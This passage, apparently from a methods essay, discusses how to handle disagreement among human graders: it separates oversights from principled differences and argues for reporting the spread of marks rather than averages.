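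The objection is also strongest where graders hold different views, but many disagreements come from oversights. The medical teachers changed their marks when they reread the answers, and translators agreed with many of the errors a colleague had marked. Showing each grader what the other saw can help separate the two cases, because a grader who missed something will usually change the mark and one with a different principle will not.

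When no decision requires a single mark, researchers can report the spread. The three examiners gave item C1 marks of 1, 7 and 8. The average is 5.3, although no examiner gave a mark between 1 and 7. Reporting all three marks, and that two of the three would pass the item, takes hardly more space and is far more informative. For a set of answers, a study could publish every grader's marks or the share of graders who considered each answer unsafe.

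With a large enough panel, researchers can look for groups of graders who share a perspective. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* does this with judgements of racism in texts, and gives each text a separate score for each group.

Reporting the spread also has drawbacks. Estimating a range of opinion takes many graders, and three marks can easily miss a common view. The spread also mixes principled differences with mistakes, so it is easier to interpret if graders have had a chance to correct their mistakes first. The original marks should be kept alongside the revised ones, because graders can also give up a reasonable minority view during discussion.
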